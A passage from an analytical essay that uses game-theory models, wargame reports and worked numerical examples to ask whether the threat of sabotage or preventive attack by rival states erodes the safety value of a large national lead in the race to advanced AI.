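The left-hand side is the improvement in a country's chances multiplied by the prize spread. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30 percent. The left-hand side is then 16. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and each expects 50, although each would expect 60 if both kept to the baseline. If c is 30, a country that accelerates alone expects only 46, so both can hold back. They may still race if each expects the other to.

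Neither country can attack in this model, but sabotage could be added without changing the mathematics. With only two players, cutting the rival's chance from 50 to 30 percent is the same as raising one's own from 50 to 70. If c were the loss to both countries from the resulting conflict, "accelerate" could be relabelled "sabotage" and the table would stay the same. This makes the model useful for asking how large a prize would justify the risk of war. But it treats a missile strike like a bigger research budget and leaves out retaliation by the victim.

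Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. Until it arrives, the countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. If each chooses a pace and sticks to it, both can hold back as long as

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

C is what a country earns per round when both hold back, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. When c is 10, the part in square brackets is 6. C then needs to exceed F by only 0.67 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, but by 6 if the chance is 50 percent. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when both countries think AGI is close.

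### When catastrophe fails to deter

In Abraham and colleagues' model, a large enough shared danger makes restraint possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, finds that the danger makes no difference once the race is under way. Two identical players decide when to deploy AGI, and whoever deploys first becomes the leader. AGI is worth V. It is safe with probability π and otherwise causes a catastrophe in which each player loses D. Deployment costs I, and the follower gets a share S of the value.

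- The leader expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- The follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a player compares the two positions. If the follower gets nothing, leading is better once V exceeds I/π. But deployment is worthwhile in itself only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

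Suppose I is 10, π is 50 percent and D is 100. Players then deploy once AGI is worth 20, even though they expect to gain from deployment only if it is worth more than 120. If AGI is worth 100, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 50, so leading is still better. Raising D to 1,000 leaves the first threshold at 20 and raises the second to 1,020. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region between the two thresholds but doesn't delay deployment.

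A nuclear first strike is different because a state that waits can expect to survive, as long as its rival believes it would retaliate. Its payoff from waiting is therefore about zero. With the same figures, where π is now the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, a state would strike only if victory were worth more than 120. If the loss from nuclear war were ten times as large, victory would have to be worth more than 1,020.

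Tan's result depends on assuming that if one player holds back, the other deploys AI that is just as dangerous. Suppose instead that if one player waits, its rival deploys later, when the rival's AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. With D at 1,000 and V at 100, a player expects to lose 460 by deploying now but only 200 by waiting. In this case, a larger catastrophe does give players more reason to delay. But it gives a player who thinks its rival is more careless more reason to deploy first. If that player gives its own AI a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, it would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

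Tan doesn't let the players attack, and adding that option would change how catastrophe affects them. Suppose an attack was certain to stop the rival and let the attacker hold back too. With V at 100 and D at 100, a player that expects to lose 10 by deploying would prefer to attack if doing so cost less than 10. With D at 1,000, it would attack at any cost up to 460. A danger that doesn't slow the race could therefore be a strong reason for sabotage, unless the attack itself risked a disaster.

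Tan also considers players who can monitor each other. If monitoring shows that a rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, the leader can ignore it and work on safety. This supports the case for a large lead, but only until the leader is close to deployment. A laggard that can see this may then rush out an unsafe system of its own to avoid losing everything. A laggard with nothing ready to deploy might consider attacking instead.

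One of Tan's remedies is to give the follower a share of the prize, much as Lazear recommended narrowing the pay gap between winners and losers. In the example with D at 100, a 45 percent share would be enough to delay deployment until it benefited the two players together.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) explicitly connect a lead in the AI race to the risk of attack. They criticise proposals for an American superintelligence project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Supporters of a race to superintelligence assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that, if they are true, China and Russia should regard an American project as a threat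 to their survival and consider attacking it.

They see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war.

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they wouldn't be racing to build it, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- It might hide how far it had got. This would be difficult, because rivals can monitor data centres, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
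- Its rivals might think they had a good enough chance of winning. But then the race would be close, and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

The third case most weakens the argument for a large lead, because the lead that provides a safety margin also takes away the rivals' hope of winning. Pulling ahead gradually doesn't solve this, since rivals can see where the race is going and intervene early. Better security doesn't solve it either, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the leader's work have more reason to attack. Strict secrecy would also tend to concentrate the project in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage.

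The argument is weaker if governments are slow to accept what superintelligence could do. A leader might then get far ahead before anyone decided to stop it, and its rivals could remain doubtful for longer than it did. An attacker would also have to believe that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for China as an American victory in the race, but they think China might expect that a cyberattack or a conventional strike would not lead to it.

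They describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each country gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these figures, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will, so inspections wouldn't have to be perfect.

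The low payoff from racing alone reflects Katzke and Futerman's view that even the winner would face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. If racing alone were worth 11 instead of 2, their game would become a prisoner's dilemma. They and Root can describe the same rivalry and reach different conclusions about restraint because they disagree about what a country would gain by acting alone. Made-up payoffs can help identify that disagreement, but settling it would require evidence about what governments believe.

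### When would a government attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, look at those beliefs more directly. Instead of assigning payoffs, they identify what would push political leaders towards a preventive attack and apply it to three scenarios. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables from the version published by RAND:

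- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how well different preventive measures would work
- how much those measures would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either through war or because the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

As a rough example, suppose a government would lose 100 units in a conflict with a stronger rival and thinks such a conflict is 50 percent likely. An attack with a 60 percent chance of preventing the shift in power would reduce that expected loss by 30, so the government would not attack if the attack itself would cause a loss of 40. If it became 90 percent sure of the conflict, the attack would reduce the expected loss by 54, and it would attack even if the rival's technology had not changed.

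Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is more likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and more likely still if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind has more time to catch up and less reason to attack. Clark points out that people who advise governments could make war more likely by convincing leaders that AGI will be enormously powerful.

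Even so, Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think a preventive war is more likely to be started by a country that already has AGI and wants to preserve its monopoly by attacking a rival that is about to get it than by a country trying to prevent a rival's monopoly. Katzke and Futerman worry mainly about the second case. The history of attacks on nuclear programmes fits Burdette and Demelash's ranking better, since most attackers were ahead of their targets.

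A country with AGI might have better weapons and less reason to fear retaliation if it attacked. Its rivals would have had to attack earlier, when they were less sure what AGI could do. But ranking an attack by the leader as more likely than an attack on the leader is a judgment about events that have never happened. Even if the ranking is right, an attack on the leader could still be likely enough to matter.

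To discourage attacks, the RAND version recommends spreading AGI development over several well-protected data centres, so that losing one would not stop the work. Secrets could be harder to keep this way than in the concentrated project that Katzke and Futerman describe.

### Two identical players

The contest models discussed earlier let players choose how much to sabotage and, when there are at least three players, whom to target. In these AI games, each country has only one rival and makes a single choice, such as whether to attack. The games therefore can't show whether a third country would target the United States or China, or leave the attack to someone else.

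A third player can greatly change the incentive to attack. Suppose the prize spread is 80, as in the example based on Abraham and colleagues, and an attack that knocks a rival out of the race costs the attacker 30. With two equal players, a successful attack raises the attacker's chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent. That gain is worth 40, which is more than the attack costs, so each player has reason to attack.

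Now suppose the leader still has a 50 percent chance, but a second country has 30 percent and a third has 20 percent. If either rival knocked the leader out, the two rivals' chances would rise to 60 and 40 percent. The attack would be worth 24 to the second country and 16 to the third. Neither would attack alone, because its own gain is less than the cost, even though their combined gain of 40 exceeds it. Two-player games may therefore overstate the danger to a leader with several rivals, unless those rivals can share the cost of an attack.

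The players also start out identical in the games of Abraham and colleagues, Tan, and Katzke and Futerman, so there is no frontrunner. We can add one to the two-player example by giving the leader an 80 percent chance of winning. A knockout attack is then worth 64 to the laggard but only 16 to the leader, so if attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by 30, only the laggard would attack. If an attack could shift the chance of winning by no more than 20 percentage points, it would be worth 16 to either side and neither would attack.

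### Crises played by people

Role-playing games can include more players and more choices. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe Intelligence Rising, a game about how AI might develop, drawing on the experience of facilitators who ran it 43 times over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game typically has four teams, some of which play governments such as the United States and China. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers described growing concern about this over the years.

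Katzke and Futerman cite the same game as evidence that runners-up attack, but they describe the attacks as regular, while Axios says they happen only sometimes. According to an explanation they quote, the country that is behind may feel justified in attacking if no treaty protects other countries' autonomy after such AI arrives, because it sees the AI as a threat to its existence. If so, a leader might reduce the danger by making credible promises to its rivals as well as defending its data centres.

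In the simulations that Abecassis described, by contrast, the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other covertly and neither was stopped. The results may differ because of the players or because of what the organisers allowed them to do. If the rules let the first country to deploy dominate everyone else, the laggard has a strong reason to attack from the start.

The way organisers present a crisis can also affect how participants respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government during an imagined AI crisis, with someone playing the National Security Advisor. Those who thought being first would bring a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. This fits Burdette and Demelash's account of when attacks are most likely, although people who were already inclined to be aggressive may also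 have been more likely to see such an advantage.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* defends wargames for studying human judgment under pressure when there are few or no real cases, as with nuclear war between states. Wargames can reveal options and misunderstandings that a two-by-two table leaves out. But participants know that nobody will die if they order a strike, and we can't estimate from 43 sessions of a game how often real governments would order one.

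Random assignment can make such games better evidence about causes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the American think tank ran as a randomised trial in 2023. Organisers of AI race games could test the effect of a lead the same way, by randomly assigning some groups a leader three months ahead and others a leader two years ahead, then comparing the number of attacks.

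## Whether the threat of sabotage erases the safety value of a large AI lead

Supporters of a large AI lead expect it to let the leader take precautions without losing the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this idea, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which equals the chance that its AI will succeed instead of causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

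A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who succeeds when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the gap between it and the second team, Δ.

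1. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ.
2. If the follower does this, it expects to get about s − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e).
4. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as Δ is at least es. The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is larger than e.

When the enmity e is 1, a gap of 0.3 gives the leader's AI a 30 percent chance of success, and a gap of 0.6 gives it 60 percent. Halving e helps as much as doubling the gap. Additional teams raise the chance of disaster because the top two are then usually closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

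Teams in this model cannot attack each other, so the follower can respond to a lead only by taking more risks itself. The model also assumes that enmity stays the same however large the lead is, but a government that fears domination may find a rival's victory more alarming when the gap is large. Suppose enmity (e) is 0.5 when the gap is 0.3 but rises to 1 when the gap is 0.6. The leader can maintain 60 percent safety in both cases, so doubling its lead does not improve safety, even without an attack.

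### Comparing six months with twelve

A made-up example shows how attacks could change the value of a lead. Suppose a leader six months ahead faces a 10 percent chance of attack. If the leader is twelve months ahead, its rivals are more alarmed and the chance is 40 percent. In either case, an attack sets the leader back ten months.

| | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin if nobody attacks | 6 months | 12 months |
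| Safety margin after an attack | None | 2 months |
| Average safety margin | 5.4 months | 8 months |
| Safety margin available with 90% confidence | 6 months | 2 months |

The longer lead is better on average, but a leader that wants to be 90 percent sure of its safety margin does better with the shorter one. If 60 percent were enough, it could count on all twelve months of the longer lead. At 90 percent, the margin it can count on from the longer lead drops from twelve months to two once the chance of attack passes 10 percent, and is the same whether that chance is 11 percent or 40 percent. The longer lead becomes worse on average only if the chance of attack exceeds 66 percent.

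Whether a longer lead is safer also depends on how much damage an attack does. If an attack set back a leader with a twelve-month lead by six months or less, the leader would still be at least six months ahead, so the longer lead could not be worse than a six-month one.

The best lead also depends on how much time the safety work takes.

| Time needed for safety work | Chance that a six-month lead is enough | Chance that a twelve-month lead is enough |
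|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 months | 90% | 100% |
| More than 2 and up to 6 months | 90% | 60% |
| More than 6 and up to 12 months | 0% | 60% |

The shorter lead is better only in the middle row. If making the AI safe takes nine months, a six-month lead is too short however peaceful the rivals are, and the leader may have to accept a higher risk of attack to have any chance of finishing the work.

### The window before a lead becomes decisive

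The example assumes that a larger lead makes an attack more likely. Gürtler and Münster's tournament suggests the opposite for very large leads, since rivals leave a leader alone once they can't catch it. Katzke and Futerman, however, expect an American lead to provoke China and Russia.

The two claims concern different moments. Gürtler and Münster consider rivals who decide whether to attack when the leader can no longer be caught, whereas Katzke and Futerman consider rivals who see such a lead coming and can still prevent it. The rivals in the second case also fear the leader's success itself, as they do under MAIM.

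As the leader advances, its rivals become more certain that it will dominate them, but an attack becomes less likely to stop the leader. In the following made-up example, a rival would lose 100 if the leader dominated it and 20 if it attacked.

| Leader's position | Rival's estimate that the leader will dominate | Chance that an attack would prevent this | Expected loss avoided by attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
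| Slightly ahead | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| Clearly ahead | 40% | 70% | 28 |
| Close to a decisive advantage | 80% | 40% | 32 |
| Decisive advantage achieved | 100% | 5% | 5 |

The rival attacks only in the two middle rows, which mark the window of danger that the models of preventive war also imply. We can't tell from the length of a lead in months whether the leader is in that window, because a leader that is a year ahead might be years away from any military advantage or might already have one.

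The speed of AI progress matters here, as it did for red lines. Delaney adds that if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. He thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. However, influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China might recognise the threat late.

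Mazarr, who expects gradual and uneven progress, doubts that there will be such a window. Even where AI makes great advances, people will need time to test discoveries and manufacture new products, so a lead in AI may take years to produce an advantage in power. But he acknowledges that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. A government that wrongly expected its rival to gain a sudden advantage might still attack.

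### Can the leader get through the window safely?

A leader might try to shorten the period when it is vulnerable to sabotage by rushing to superintelligence. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues point out that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the attack. But it might have to rely on its new AI for defence before spending any time making it safe. If it did the safety work first, it would be vulnerable for longer.

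Rendall and colleagues find a similar problem in Aschenbrenner's argument for a "healthy lead". They object that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

They also question his assumption that the United States would make safety an important goal. In their view, the Trump administration has pursued dominance while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its developers intended. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because it gains nothing from skimping on precautions once it is sure to win. A real government might instead use its lead to get further ahead.

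Secrecy could delay the start of the window, but it doesn't always make a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is least dangerous when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, capabilities between 0 and 1, and enmity (e) set at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent in that case, compared with 67 percent when every team knows all the capabilities. But a leader can't avoid knowing its own progress. If each team knows only its own capability, the race can be safer or more dangerous than with full information, depending partly on the enmity between the teams.

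Secrecy can also lead to mistaken attacks, as in the earlier game of hidden investment. Balancing the two dangers is difficult. Under Mazarr's plan, the United States would hide AI infrastructure while offering assurances about its intentions, but China might not believe those assurances if it couldn't see what was hidden.

Protecting data centres and spreading them out could reduce the damage from an attack even if it didn't prevent one. But Delaney notes that this would take a lot of time and money, which might let China catch up. Suppose the leader in the earlier example spends three months of its twelve-month lead on protection, and the chance of attack stays at 40 percent. If an attack would now set the leader back four months instead of ten, it can count on five months for safety instead of two. If the setback would still be eight months, it can count on only one month, which is less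 than it would have had without protection.

Some attacks might not require any damage. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in American AI, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then hesitate to use its own models for sensitive military work. Protecting buildings wouldn't remove this doubt, and checking the models could take up time that the leader had set aside for other safety work.

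Frelinger and Mueller give resilience a larger role. Their AGI Rideout strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. This requires a resilient AI industry and ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A country that could survive being second would have less need for a large lead.

If its rivals had the same confidence, they would also have less reason to attack. If better defences reduced the rival's loss from domination in the example from 100 to 50, an attack would prevent an expected loss of at most 16. That is less than the 20 the rival would lose by attacking, so an attack would never be worthwhile. The leader's own defences wouldn't achieve this, because its rivals are the ones who fear domination. The leader may therefore benefit if its rivals have nuclear forces that can survive an attack.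 Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect such forces even against superintelligence.

### Making a lead less threatening

The leader could also try to convince its rivals that it wouldn't use its advantage to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might do this without giving up its lead. The paper argues that governments should consider this approach alongside other ways to avoid a preventive war, but doesn't claim that it is the best one.

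In the formal version, the United States knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival doesn't. The United States sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains a decisive advantage.

Making an expensive gesture in advance doesn't show that a government is not aggressive, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an early war. It would make the same gesture, wait until it was dominant and then attack. A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise can work, but it must be at least as large as an aggressive government's gain from breaking the promise. Damage to the country's reputation probably wouldn't be enough, since a dominant state might no longer care what others thought of it.

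One speculative solution is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But with superintelligence, the United States might be willing to lose the chips in order to dominate, or be able to take them back by force. More conventional measures include requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Some reassurances could backfire, such as new rules for AI-derived weapons, which might suggest that the United States was about to have such weapons.

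Even a sincere promise may not last, because leaders can leave office or change their minds. If the rival would lose c from a preventive war and V from being crushed later, it refrains from attacking only if the chance that a restrained United States turns aggressive is at most c/V. With c at 20 and V at 100, that limit is 20 percent.

A rival needs less reassurance about how the United States would use a decisive advantage if it doubts that the United States will get one. It might put the chance that such an advantage is possible at 60 percent, the chance that the United States would then get it at 60 percent, and the chance that the United States would then use it aggressively at 60 percent. The chance of all three is just under 22 percent, so reducing the last figure to 55 percent would bring the total below the limit of 20 percent. If the rival were certain of the first two, the last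 figure would have to fall to 20 percent. Small reassurances may therefore work early on but be far too weak by the time a decisive advantage is close.

Reassurance could also reduce the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and sharing the benefits of AI, such as treatments for disease, might too. The leader's safety level in the model is Δ/e, the gap divided by the enmity, so halving the enmity would allow as much additional safety as doubling the gap, without making the leader look more threatening.

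Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share research on AI safety, even with rivals, because no country wants another to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A small change to the model shows how sharing could help. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by k instead of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/(ke). With a gap of 0.3 and e at 1, research that halved k from 1 to 0.5 would raise the leader's chance of success from 30 to 60 percent. But some safety techniques also make AI more useful, so sharing them might narrow the gap.

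### Slowing down together

An agreement to slow down could provide time for safety work without anyone needing a lead. If the United States and China both paused for a year, each would have an extra year for that work. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack American AI would probably also accept limits on its own AI. If China kept racing while attacking, the United States would likely escalate.

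But a simple pause would leave the gap between the United States and China unchanged. China might refuse an agreement that preserved a large American lead, particularly if it expected the United States to resume development from a stronger position. The United States could offer to let China catch up partway. In the earlier example, a leader that gave up six months of a twelve-month lead could count on six months for safety instead of two.

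Each country would also need to check that the other was complying. Delaney warns that without verification, each would be under pressure to break the agreement first. Like sabotage, limits on computing power may stop working once better algorithms reduce the need for huge data centres. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research could succeed even if broader agreements fail.

### When delay or fear helps

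Sabotage may not reduce the time for safety work as much as the example suggests. If the leader is twelve months ahead, an attack that delays it by ten months doesn't change when the follower finishes. The leader still has the twelve months between its original finish date and the follower's, but it can work on its finished system for only the last two instead of all twelve, and has only weaker systems until then.

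Suppose a month of safety work on weaker systems is worth half as much as a month on the finished one. The ten months of delay are then worth five, giving the leader the equivalent of seven months, more than the six it could count on with the shorter lead. The longer lead provides more effective time for safety work as long as a month on weaker systems is worth more than 40 percent of a month on the finished one.

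This calculation holds only if safety researchers can continue their work after the attack. If the attack destroyed many of the leader's chips, the researchers would have less computing power for experiments. Delaney also lists assassinations of leading AI researchers among the possible attacks, and these could set back safety as well as capability.

The value of a delay also depends on the risk of war. Suppose a confrontation led to a slowdown that cut the chance of losing control of AI from 30 to 15 percent, but also created a 10 percent chance of nuclear war. Counting only these two dangers, the slowdown would be worthwhile unless nuclear war were more than 1.5 times as bad as losing control.

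Fear of sabotage could have a similar effect without an attack. Delaney notes that if the American government expected China to attack and thought it would have to back down, its best choice might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. A secret race would be less reassuring, since it would be harder to regulate and could still provoke an attack if China discovered it.

China might also be too afraid of retaliation to attack. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the United States might see a limited strike as the start of something larger. If the expected penalty for attacking in the window example were 40 instead of 20, the rival would not attack at any stage. China might also hold back because it expected to keep up by stealing model weights, although it might not have enough chips to compete even with the same models.

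The United States could strengthen this deterrent by threatening severe retaliation. A believable threat would protect the safety margin, but it would also remove one of the country's reasons not to race. The extra time would make AI safer only if the government and AI companies chose to use it for safety.
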